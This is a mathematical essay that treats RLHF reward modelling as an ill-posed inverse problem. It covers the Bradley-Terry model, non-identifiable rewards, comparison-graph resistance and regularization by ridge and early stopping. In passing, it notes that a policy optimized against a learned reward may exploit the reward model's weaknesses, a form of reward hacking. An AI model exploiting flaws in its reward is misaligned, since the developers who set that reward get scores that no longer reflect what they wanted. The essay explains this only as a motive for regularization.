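# Reward learning as an ill-posed inverse problem, and what regularization theory prescribes for it

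## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what an inverse problem is

Reward learning fits a numerical score to human judgements so that developers can train a machine to score well. The machine is now often a large language model, and the judgements often have the form "answer A is better than answer B". The score comes from a *reward model*, a function r that gives every response a number, including the many that nobody has compared. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

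Fitting r means using the judges' judgements to infer their presumed cause, which is how good the judges find each response. Mathematicians call inferring a cause from its effect an inverse problem. Regularization theory is their body of results on why such problems are hard to solve and how to solve them approximately.

Reward learning is useful because rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, which people can do even though it is hard to state exactly how a driver should trade one aim off against another. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) says more generally that it is very difficult to create a reward that never encourages undesirable behaviour. With language models, there is also the problem that politeness or tone has no single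 correct answer that an annotator could write out, and people find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Fit the reward, then optimize against it

Liu and colleagues take an example comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Asked whether it knew who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer. The data for fitting a reward are then the prompt x, the winner y_w and the loser y_l, with no numerical score for either answer.

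The numbers come from an assumption about how judges choose. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The Bradley-Terry model says that A beats B with probability

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Equal rewards give even odds. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to derive the formula. The derivation assumes that the judge perceives each reward with a random error added and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve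 with a longer right tail), the better response's chance of winning is exactly the logistic function σ of the reward gap.

Given n comparisons, the first step of RLHF chooses the r that makes the observed choices most probable. It maximizes the average log-likelihood

ℓ(r) = (1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, y_w,i) − r(xᵢ, y_l,i)).

If a model scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, its penalty on that comparison is 0.31 (minus the logarithm of 0.73). The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the model scores the loser 1 higher.

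In practice, r is usually a pretrained language model whose final output layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. If all the layers below the new one are frozen, each response has a fixed list of features φ(x, y), with 4,096 features in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = η·φ(x, y), and maximizing ℓ is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the winner's features and the loser's. Developers often train all the layers instead, which changes the features too, but much of the available theory covers only the frozen case.

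The second step takes r as given and trains a *policy* π, the rule by which the language model assigns probabilities to responses. The objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before this stage and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved away from it. The penalty is there because the learned reward is imperfect: without it, Liu and colleagues note, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

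If π could be any distribution, the best one would have the closed form π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Training only approximates it, because summing over all possible responses is infeasible, but the formula shows how an error in r affects the result. If β is 0.1 and r is 0.5 too high for one response, the odds of that response against any correctly scored one rise by a factor of e⁵, about 148. The size of the errors in r and which responses they affect therefore both matter a good deal.

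### Why undoing a blur goes wrong

Tan and Fox, in *Introduction to Inverse Problems*, describe an inverse problem as one where "we measure an effect and want to determine the cause". The forward problem goes from cause to effect and is usually easier. In their leading example, a blurred photograph, the sharp picture f is the cause, the blur A is the forward map, and the camera records d = A(f) + noise.

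*Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (Embree, 2025) works through the example for a one-dimensional picture, a row of grey values. Blurring replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood. On a computer, a matrix **A** multiplies the picture **f** to give the blurred picture, **Af** = **b**, and sharpening should be the reverse, **f** = **A**⁻¹**b**. With 100 grid points, Embree added random noise to **b** with a standard deviation of one thousandth of the length of the vector **b**, too little to show in a plot. The picture recovered from the noisy **b** was bad. With ten times the noise, the recovered picture was useless, and the blurred, noisy picture gave a better impression of the true one than the "sharpened" version did.

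Better cameras would not help much. In another run, Embree blurred a barcode made up of 570 values, each zero or one, and added no noise. The computer's rounding errors alone produced recovered values more than 100 times too large.

The cause is easy to find if we treat the picture as a sum of regular stripe patterns, some broad and some fine. As an example, we use a blur that averages over a window one twentieth of the picture's width, and we ignore the edges.

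- A pattern with one stripe cycle across the whole picture survives with 99.6% of its contrast.
- A pattern with 19 cycles keeps about 5%, because each window now covers nearly one full cycle and light and dark almost cancel.
- At exactly 20 cycles they cancel completely and the pattern vanishes.

Exact inversion restores each pattern's contrast by dividing by the fraction that survived. For the 19-cycle pattern, that means multiplying both the signal and any noise that looks like 19 cycles by 19. At 19.9 cycles the factor is about 199. Noise contains a little of every pattern, and the finest patterns that survive the blur get the largest multipliers. Girod (2013) likewise notes in *Image Deconvolution* that the naive inverse filter amplifies noise wherever the blur lets almost nothing through.

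The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard had set out in 1902 what a problem needs if this is not to happen. A problem is *well-posed* if it meets three conditions:

1. **Existence:** every possible set of data has a solution.
2. **Uniqueness:** no set of data has more than one solution.
3. **Stability:** the solution depends continuously on the data, so that a small enough error in the data causes only a small error in the solution.

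A problem that fails any of these conditions is *ill-posed*. Deblurring can fail all three. A noisy photograph may contain speckle too sharp for blurring to produce, so no sharp picture, once blurred, matches it exactly. Adding the 20-cycle pattern to the original leaves the blurred photograph unchanged. As the frequency approaches 20 cycles from below, the multiplier grows without limit.

Tan and Fox argue that most correctly stated inverse problems turn out to be ill-posed, and that hospitals nevertheless solve one every day to make CT scans. They are responding to Hadamard, who thought ill-posed problems were artificial and came from asking a physical question wrongly.

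Strictly speaking, a linear problem with finitely many unknowns and a unique solution always meets the stability condition, because the largest multiplier is finite, though it can still be enormous. The usual measure is the condition number, which limits how many times larger the relative error in the solution can be than the relative error in the data. A problem with a very large condition number is, strictly, *ill-conditioned*, but Tan and Fox follow the common habit of calling it ill-posed. This usage is convenient for reward models, which also have finitely many parameters.

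### The reward as the unknown

Reward learning fits the same scheme once each part has its counterpart.

| | Deblurring | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | the sharp picture | the reward r |
| Forward map | average over a neighbourhood | take differences, then apply σ |
| Exact data | the blurred picture | the true preference probabilities |
| Noise | errors in the camera | labels that depart from those probabilities |
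| Data in hand | the noisy photograph | the labels |

The forward map first takes differences between scores, which is a linear operation, like blurring. It then applies σ, which is nonlinear because it maps every difference, however large, into the range between 0 and 1. Comparisons don't determine a unique reward, because adding a constant to every score leaves all the differences unchanged. The next section covers what else comparisons leave undetermined.

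The noise needs more care than it does for a camera. If A truly beats B 73% of the time, a single label records a win rate of either 100% or 0%, and the frequency from 100 labels on that pair is typically off by about 4 percentage points. *Variational Regularization in Inverse Problems and Machine Learning* (Burger, 2021) defines noise for learning problems in general. The exact data are the whole probability distribution from which examples come, the observed data are the finite sample, and the noise level is the distance between the two. If the sample comes from a different population than the intended one, the distance between the populations adds to the error. For rewards, this would cover annotators who differ from the eventual users, and collecting more labels from the same annotators would not remove this error.

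### Where the framing comes from

The standard remedy for unstable inversion is Tikhonov regularization, which minimizes ‖Af − g‖² + λ‖f‖² instead of solving Af = g exactly. The solution fits the data slightly worse but is smaller and more stable. According to Burger, this and related methods replace the ill-posed problem with a family of well-posed ones whose solutions approach the right answer as the noise and λ go to zero together. Stopping an iterative fit early is another method of this kind.

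The study of reward learning as an inverse problem began with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour, such as an expert's driving, rather than from comparisons. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, Stuart Russell observed in 1998 that this problem is ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Russell, 2000) then characterized the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose from the set, picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. In present terms this heuristic is a regularizer, although it deals with uniqueness and not with noise.

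Later work accounted for noise. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) select one standard reward from all those compatible with an expert's behaviour, and prove how fast an estimate of it improves with the number of observations. They treat the step from estimated behaviour to reward as an inverse problem in which errors propagate. Their theorems concern demonstrations, so they do not transfer directly to comparisons.

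The link between regularization theory and machine learning at large took longer to make precise than one might expect, given how alike the formulas look. As late as their first paper on the subject, Rosasco, Caponnetto and colleagues, in *Learning, Regularization and Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, could write that there was no formal evidence that learning from examples is an inverse problem at all. The same group supplied the full argument a year later: De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2005), in *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem*, proved the connection for kernel methods, which search a space of functions equipped with a measure of size, ‖f‖. Their forward map does nothing more than read off a function's values at the inputs. The noise is what one loses by seeing only ℓ examples, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√ℓ, so four times the data halve it. The effect of that noise on predictions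 is at most

δ₁/(2√λ) + Mδ₂/(4λ),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two parts of the noise and M bounds the size of the outputs. The λ in both denominators is the deblurring lesson again: the weaker the regularization, the more the noise can do.

That paper covers only squared error. De Vito and colleagues wrote that with other losses the problem becomes a nonlinear ill-posed one, whose theory is "much less developed" than that of the linear one. The Bradley-Terry likelihood, used to learn rewards from comparisons, is one of those losses.

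Inverse-problem theory and learning theory also define success differently. Inverse-problem theory requires the recovered f to be close to the true one, while learning theory requires only good predictions on average over inputs like those in the sample, which is a weaker demand. In the kernel setting, closeness in the norm ‖f‖ bounds the error at every input, while a good average permits large errors on rare ones. Optimization pushes the policy toward responses with unusually high scores, so a reward model that is right on average may still be wrong on the responses the policy ends up producing.

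### Three practical questions

Anyone who fits a reward model has to decide how large to make it, how long to train it, and how much to trust its scores on responses unlike those in the comparisons. Regularization theory offers guidance on all three decisions, but that guidance is more authoritative for some than for others.

Some results are theorems about reward models themselves. For example, the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on differences in reward, whatever the architecture. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) bounds the average squared error in those differences by the complexity of the model class plus a term that shrinks with more data, all divided by a constant that measures how well the comparisons connect the responses. The bound is looser when the model class is more complex or the comparisons connect the responses less well.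 It is relevant to how large a reward model should be and how far to trust it, but a developer can't choose the number of parameters from the bound alone.

The more precise prescriptions, such as how large to make λ at a given noise level or when to stop training, come from linear, kernel and logistic models. They apply fairly directly to a reward that is a weighted sum of frozen features. Zeng and colleagues explicitly say that many alignment methods solve inverse problems, much as engineers reconstruct signals, but the theorems don't necessarily apply to those methods. For a language model trained end to end, the advice on size and training time is an analogy, and we need experiments to find out how well it holds.

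## Why comparisons do not determine the reward

Reward learning can fail each of Hadamard's three conditions: existence, uniqueness and stability. The distinction matters because more labels fix only some of these failures.

### No reward fits, or none is best

Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, and no reward can match them because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such cycles are the only obstacle when a reward just has to rank every pair as the majority does, and that they arise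 under mild assumptions about how individual rankings vary.

The Bradley-Terry model is stricter because the reward gaps between responses must add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both gaps are about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. If judges instead choose A over C 80% of the time, the responses can still be ranked, but no reward reproduces all three probabilities. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, but a reward has only nine free gaps to match them. For n responses, Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 probabilities against n − 1 parameters. This mismatch alone makes an exact fit unlikely.

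Developers fit scores by maximizing the likelihood, so a solution exists if the likelihood has a maximum, even when no scores match the votes exactly. For the cycle above, the likelihood is highest when all three scores are equal. These scores are finite but fit poorly, because they predict 50% where the votes split 67 to 33.

The Bradley–Terry likelihood can lack a finite maximum when the data are too consistent. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that it has a unique, finite maximum if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) restates this condition. If one group has never lost to the other, raising all its scores by the same amount never lowers the likelihood, and raises it if the groups have met. In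 the simplest case, an answer has lost its only comparison, and its best score is minus infinity.

Chance alone can make the estimated reward gap between two answers infinite. If the true gap is 5, the better answer wins each comparison with probability 99.3%, so there is a 51% chance that it wins all 100 comparisons. The estimated gap is then infinite. If it loses just one of the 100, the estimate is 4.6.

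A typical reward-modelling dataset has too few comparisons to determine a separate score for each response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such datasets with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by user votes. The Arena data it cites cover 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appears in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. If every response had its own free score, no comparison would link one pair to another, and the fitted gap within each pair would grow without bound, whichever response won.

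Sharing parameters across responses partly solves this problem. A reward that is a weighted sum of features has to fit all the comparisons with one set of weights, so a comparison that the weights rank wrongly can limit the score gaps in other pairs. But if some set of weights ranks every comparison correctly, doubling the weights doubles every gap and lowers every penalty (from 0.31 to 0.13 for a gap of 1). Again, no finite weights are best, and gradient descent keeps increasing the scores for as long as it runs. Statisticians call such data separable. With 4,096 features, any 4,096 comparisons are separable if their feature differences are linearly independent.

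### Many rewards fit equally well

A constant added to every reward cancels out of every comparison. Annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so a constant that differs between prompts cancels too. For any function c, the reward r(x, y) + c(x) predicts exactly the same labels for these comparisons as r(x, y).

Adding c(x) to the reward does not change the best policy, because the extra factor e^(c(x)/β) in its closed form is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels when the probabilities are normalized. But it does affect comparisons of scores across prompts. For example, keeping only the answers that score above 2 as training data may select prompts with a high c(x) rather than good answers. Zeng and colleagues point out that the reward becomes unique once its value for a reference response is known. If a developer sets that value to zero by convention, the scores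 become unique but still can't be meaningfully compared across prompts.

More generally, suppose each item is a point, with a line between any two that have been compared. If the points fall into separate groups with no line between them, each group has its own free constant. Even one comparison between groups begins to fix their constants relative to each other, which no number of comparisons within the groups can do. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. They recommend comparing answers to different prompts as well, because the gaps between such answers tend to be larger and the labels are therefore more often right. These comparisons would also tie the prompts' constants together.

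Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of shared features removes some of this freedom. The remaining freedom is the null space of the problem, the set of weight changes that leave the difference in reward within every compared pair unchanged. Suppose that in every compared pair the longer answer was also more polite, by a proportional amount. The comparisons then determine the combined effect of length and politeness, but not how much each contributes. A reward for length alone fits exactly as well as a reward for politeness alone, but only the length reward would score a long, rude answer highly.

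Rewards for sequences of actions leave more room still. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much. In their setting an agent moves between states, and each transition (a state, an action and the next state) carries a reward. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ below 1 applied at each step. Several changes to the reward can be invisible:

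- *Potential shaping* gives every state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Along a trajectory the terms cancel in turn, and in the end the return changes only by −Φ(starting state).
- *Redistribution over successor states* moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.
- *Masking* changes the rewards of transitions that never occur.
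- *Scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Which of them stay invisible depends on what the learner observes. The results below assume unlimited data.

| Observed | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A policy that takes all the optimal actions and no others | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A policy that prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones (Boltzmann-rational) | potential shaping, redistribution |
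| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, masking of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | masking of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of such fragments | masking of impossible transitions, scaling, and in some environments other order-preserving changes |

The per-prompt constant is also a case of potential shaping, in which the prompt is the starting state, the response is the only action, and Φ takes a different value for each prompt. Comparisons can't detect the constant because trajectories with different starting states are never compared.

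The last two rows of the table show that, counterintuitively, noise makes the reward easier to identify. A judge who never errs reveals only which option is better, whereas a win rate of 73% or 88% also reveals by how much. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and on seeing each pair many times. One label per pair is not enough to observe that pair's win rate, so the sizes of the reward gaps have to be inferred from the parameters that pairs share.

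Behaviour is much less informative. Belomestny and colleagues give a formula for every reward compatible with a policy that maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, and it contains one free number per state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the reward has 10,000 values, and perfect knowledge of the policy leaves 1,000 degrees of freedom. Their method selects one of these rewards, but they acknowledge that this does not remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect the ambiguity to be irreducible, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know a person's actual preferences rather than just imitate their behaviour.

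This ambiguity also matters when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each state has the same expectation as rewards of 11 and −9, so no behaviour distinguishes them. If the odds shift to 90:10, the first expectation stays at 1 and the second rises to 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a reward inferred from behaviour can take any expected value wherever the transition probabilities have changed. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state.

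### Small errors in the labels, large errors in the reward

Now suppose that a reward exists and that we have settled the constants. For a single pair, inverting the Bradley-Terry model means solving p = σ(gap) for the gap, which gives

gap = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The derivative of the right-hand side, 1/(p(1 − p)), is the amplification factor, which multiplies a small error in the win probability. In terms of the gap u, it equals 2 + e^u + e^(−u). At a gap of 0 it is 4, so an error of 0.01 in the probability moves the gap by 0.04. At a gap of 4 it is about 57, and the same error moves the gap by about 0.6 in the straight-line approximation. The exact change is 0.82 for an upward error and 0.45 for a downward one. An upward error of 0.018 at that point makes the gap infinite.

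Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how such an error spreads to pairs that nobody compared. In their example, A beats C with probability 0.99 and C beats B with probability 0.02. Two reward models learn the second probability exactly and miss the first by 1% in opposite directions, so that one has 0.9999 and the other 0.9801. For A against B, the second model predicts an even contest and the first a near-certain win for A. (The paper prints 0.96 for that win, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

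Sampling noise is kinder than a fixed error, since the observed win rate of a lopsided pair fluctuates less. After m comparisons its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/m). Multiplying by the amplification factor gives the standard error of the estimated gap:

1/√(m · p(1 − p)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a hundred comparisons estimate the reward gap between two responses with a standard error of 0.2 if the pair is evenly matched and 0.75 if the true gap is 4. Reducing the error to 0.2 for the second pair takes about 1,400 comparisons.

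Sun and colleagues give a bound for neural networks trained on fixed embeddings (numerical summaries of the responses) that contains the same factor 1/(p(1 − p)), and they conclude that annotators should compare responses that are close in reward. This seems to conflict with their argument for cross-prompt comparisons, which is that larger reward gaps produce more correct labels. In their calculation, a tenfold increase in reward variance raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%. Both points are right, but a correct label on a pair with a large gap helps rank the responses and provides little information about the size of the gap.

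Comparing responses with closer rewards does not always make the estimate more precise. With 100 comparisons to measure a reward gap of 4, comparing the two responses directly gives a standard error of 0.75. Going through an intermediate response, with two steps of 2 and 50 comparisons per step, lowers it to 0.62. But four steps of 1, with 25 comparisons per step, give 0.90 because the errors of the steps accumulate.

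### The comparison graph

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, handle the accumulation of errors by treating the comparisons as an electrical network. Each item is a node, and each compared pair is a wire with conductance

w = m · p(1 − p),

so that a wire conducts well if the pair has many comparisons and a fairly even outcome. The graph's *Laplacian* L is a matrix that has minus the conductance of each wire in the corresponding off-diagonal entry and the total conductance at each node on the diagonal. For any vector v of changes to the scores,

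vᵀLv = Σ w_ij (v_i − v_j)²,

where the sum runs over compared pairs. Half of this is roughly how much the log-likelihood falls, on average, when the scores move away from the truth by v. If all scores move together it is zero, which is the undetermined constant again. If some other v gives a very small value, the comparisons hardly resist an error in that direction.

The *effective resistance* between two items is the resistance a meter would read between their nodes in the network. For large graphs that are well enough connected, Han and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated gap is approximately normal, with variance equal to the effective resistance. Resistances in a row add up and parallel routes lower the total, so indirect comparisons help, but longer chains of them help less. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*,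 prove that no method can achieve an error smaller than the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors.

If ten items form a chain and each of the nine neighbouring pairs has 100 near-even comparisons, each wire has conductance 100 × ¼ = 25 and resistance 0.04. The two ends are nine wires apart, so the resistance between them is 0.36 and the standard error of their reward gap is 0.6, compared with 0.2 for neighbours. For a chain, this result follows without the theorem, because each link depends only on its own 100 comparisons and the nine independent variances add up.

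The error between the ends of the chain is large because of which pairs we compare, not because we make too few comparisons. If we spread the same 900 comparisons over all 45 pairs, 20 for each, every pair has a standard error of 0.2. If we keep the chain and add 100 comparisons between the two ends, their standard error drops from 0.6 to 0.19.

A chain of comparisons determines the differences between neighbours well but leaves a slow drift from one end to the other poorly determined. It therefore loses broad patterns, unlike a blur, which loses fine ones. The largest eigenvalue of this chain's Laplacian is about 40 times its smallest nonzero one, and with 1,000 items the ratio is about 400,000.

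When the reward is linear in frozen features, reward gaps can be estimated even if no response appears in more than one comparison. Let z be the feature difference of a compared pair and p the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other. Summing over the compared pairs gives the matrix H = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ. By a standard result for logistic regression, the variance of a predicted gap with feature difference z₀ is approximately z₀ᵀH⁻¹z₀. This variance plays the role of effective resistance, and it is large when z₀ lies in a direction along which the compared pairs seldom differed.

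### Good predictions from a wrong reward

In the chain, the predictions for neighbours were as good as those from the complete design. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, where they measure the error of a fit in two ways. Prediction error is the average squared error in the score gaps of the pairs that were compared. With d items and n comparisons, it shrinks as d/n for any connected graph. Reconstruction error is the squared error in the scores themselves, and their bound for it is d/n divided by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian. Poor connectivity therefore may greatly increase reconstruction error without affecting the rate at which prediction error shrinks.

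Reward models are usually tested on their accuracy on held-out comparisons. This test therefore can't reveal the problem if the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. For the chain, the test would contain only pairs of neighbours.

With infinitely many possible responses, no constant C can guarantee that the reward error is at most C times the data error. Take a kernel space, with its measure of size ‖r‖, and assume that no function of size 1 produces a gap above some fixed B for any pair. We can pick independent directions h₁, h₂, … in this space, all of size 1, such that the squared gaps they produce add up on average over the compared pairs. Let μ_k be the average squared gap from h_k. The μ_k are non-negative and sum to at most B², so they must approach zero. Adding h_k to the reward therefore changes it by a full unit, but for large enough k it changes the compared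 gaps by as little as we like on average. The win probabilities change even less, since σ has a slope of at most ¼. Because the μ_k approach zero, the linear map from rewards to gaps is what mathematicians call *compact*, and the inverse of a compact map is always unstable if there are infinitely many directions to recover.

The severity of the problem depends on how fast μ_k falls. In *Optimal Rates for Regularization of Statistical Inverse Learning Problems*, Blanchard and Mücke (2016) derive the best possible rates for prediction and reconstruction error in linear problems with squared error. Their textbook case is recovering a function's slope from noisy values of the function. A ripple of height 0.01 is too small to see in the values, but if it is rapid enough, it changes the slope by 1. For a moderately smooth target and μ_k falling as 1/k², the prediction error shrinks as n^(−0.4)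 and the reconstruction error as n^(−0.2). Halving the prediction error therefore takes about 6 times as much data, and halving the reconstruction error takes 32 times as much. We should not expect these exponents to hold for a language model trained end to end.

Changing the distribution has much the same effect as using a stronger norm. An average squared gap error of 0.0001 can come from an error of 0.01 on every pair or an error of 1 on one pair in 10,000. A new distribution can make those rare pairs common.

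### Is a finite problem ever ill-posed?

One might object that a real reward model has finitely many parameters, so the problem of learning it may be ill-conditioned but is never ill-posed in the strict sense.

The objection holds for a fixed set of items or frozen features when the comparisons determine every direction and the gaps have a known limit. One can then calculate the worst multiplier and how many more comparisons would bring the error down to a given level, so collecting more labels is a sensible plan.

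But only linear problems are sure to have a finite largest multiplier, and the Bradley-Terry model isn't linear. Even with two items and one unknown gap u, the multiplier 2 + e^u + e^(−u) has no upper limit. Shah and colleagues had to assume a bound on the scores for this reason, and they show that the worst-case error is infinite without one. The objection also fails if the null space contains more than a constant, because more comparisons of the same kind will then not help. Even where the objection is correct, it may not help much, since the multiplier grows with the size of the problem, as in the chain of 1,000 items.

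### Does a policy need more than the ranking?

Sun and colleagues raise a different objection, arguing that a reward model is meant to find good responses and so only has to rank them correctly. Any increasing function of the true reward gives the same ranking, so it hardly matters whether a gap is 4 or 4.8. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response will win and using its log-odds as the score.

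If a system generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. Large errors in the score difference are then mostly harmless for pairs where people almost always prefer the same answer, because their order is least in doubt.

Standard RLHF uses the size of the gap between two responses' scores as well as their order. The gap divided by β determines how strongly the policy favours the higher-scoring response. A developer can offset a uniform stretching of the scores by raising β, but no single β corrects scores that are stretched in some places and compressed in others.

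Order is also insufficient when actions have uncertain results. If three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, a certain 1 is better than a 40% chance of 2 and a 60% chance of 0, which is worth 0.8 on average. If the outcomes are instead worth 0, 1 and 10, their order is the same, but the gamble is worth 4 and is better than the certain 1. Skalse and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons for this reason. Nearly all the other data sources they study are good enough for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but noiseless comparisons reveal only order, which is not enough when the environment is random.

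Finally, the ranking has to be estimated from the same comparisons as the gaps. If the true gap between the two ends of the ten-item chain is 0.3, an estimate with a standard error of 0.6 puts them in the wrong order 31% of the time. With 100 direct comparisons of those two items, the error rate would be 7%.

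## What a regularizer does

A regularizer replaces exact inversion with a family of stable maps from data to solutions, one for each strength λ. In Burger's definition, the family must meet two conditions:

- For any fixed λ, the solution depends continuously on the data. Usually a change of size δ in the data moves the solution by at most C·δ, where C depends on λ.
- As the noise vanishes, there is some way of lowering λ along with it so that the solution approaches the true one.

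Exact inversion fails the first condition. Giving every response a reward of zero is perfectly stable but fails the second. The constant C usually grows as λ falls, so λ must fall slowly enough that C·δ also goes to zero.

Burger's methods for building such a family include adding penalties, stopping early, solving the problem on a coarser grid, and smoothing the data before inverting them. Developers of reward models use versions of all four.

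### Filters for a linear problem

In the linear case, we can see exactly what happens to each part of the solution. The reward is a weighted sum of frozen features, and we write θ for the weights because η now denotes a step size. We assume for now that judges report the reward gap itself, with some noise, so we can fit θ by least squares.

Let z be the feature difference of a compared pair. The eigenvectors of the average of zzᵀ over all pairs are directions in weight space that we can fit separately. Each direction's eigenvalue s is the average squared reward gap that one unit of weight in that direction produces. The comparisons determine the weight well in directions where s is large, and the directions where s is zero lie in the null space.

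In each direction, the fit reduces to one equation, sθ = b, where b is the average product of the measured gap and the component of z in that direction. Exact inversion gives θ = b/s, which multiplies any error in b by 1/s. Three regularizers change this as follows.

*Truncation* keeps b/s wherever s is at least λ and sets θ to zero elsewhere.

*Ridge regression, as statisticians call Tikhonov's method*, minimizes sθ² − 2bθ + λθ². Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = b/(s + λ), which is the exact solution, b/s, multiplied by s/(s + λ).

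*Gradient descent* starts at θ = 0 and repeats the step θ ← θ + η(b − sθ). Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the exact solution by 1 − ηs, so after t steps θ has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)^t of the original distance. This procedure is called Landweber iteration in the inverse-problems literature.

The factor in front of b/s is the *spectral filter*.

| Eigenvalue s | Exact multiplier 1/s | Truncation at 0.01 | Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 100 gradient steps, η = 1 |
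|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A ridge penalty and early stopping of gradient descent have nearly the same effect when λ = 1/(ηt), as it is here. Both barely change the solution's components in the well-determined directions and nearly remove its component in the weakest one. Neither can multiply an error in b by more than 100, which is 1/λ for ridge and ηt for gradient descent.

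Early stopping resembles ridge for least squares in general. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, stopped at time t, has an expected squared error in the weights at most 1.69 times that of ridge at λ = 1/t, for any features and any t. The paper also shows that every iterate of ordinary gradient descent exactly solves a ridge-like problem in which the penalty differs between directions. The penalty is close to zero in directions that the data determine well. After the 100 steps in the table, it is 0.0095 for s = 0.001, 0.0058 for s = 0.01, and about 0.000003 for s = 0.1.

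The rule λ = 1/t is specific to plain gradient descent. *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) gives a matching time of √(2/λ) for gradient descent with momentum, where each step also carries over part of the previous one. For λ = 0.01 that is about 14 instead of 100, so a training time that suits plain gradient descent may be far too long with momentum.

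### Bias, variance and saturation

Shrinking a direction reduces the error that comes from noise (variance) and adds an error that would be there even with perfect data (bias). Suppose that the true weight in each of the table's four directions is 1 and that the noise gives the exact solution a variance of 0.01/s. The expected squared error, summed over the four directions, is then:

- 11.1 for exact inversion, of which 10 comes from the weakest direction
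- 4 for setting every weight to zero
- 1.56 for 100 gradient steps
- 1.51 for ridge with λ = 0.01

Ridge still has an error of 0.91 in the weakest direction, nearly all of it bias. The data there are so poor that an estimate close to zero is more accurate than one based on the data alone.

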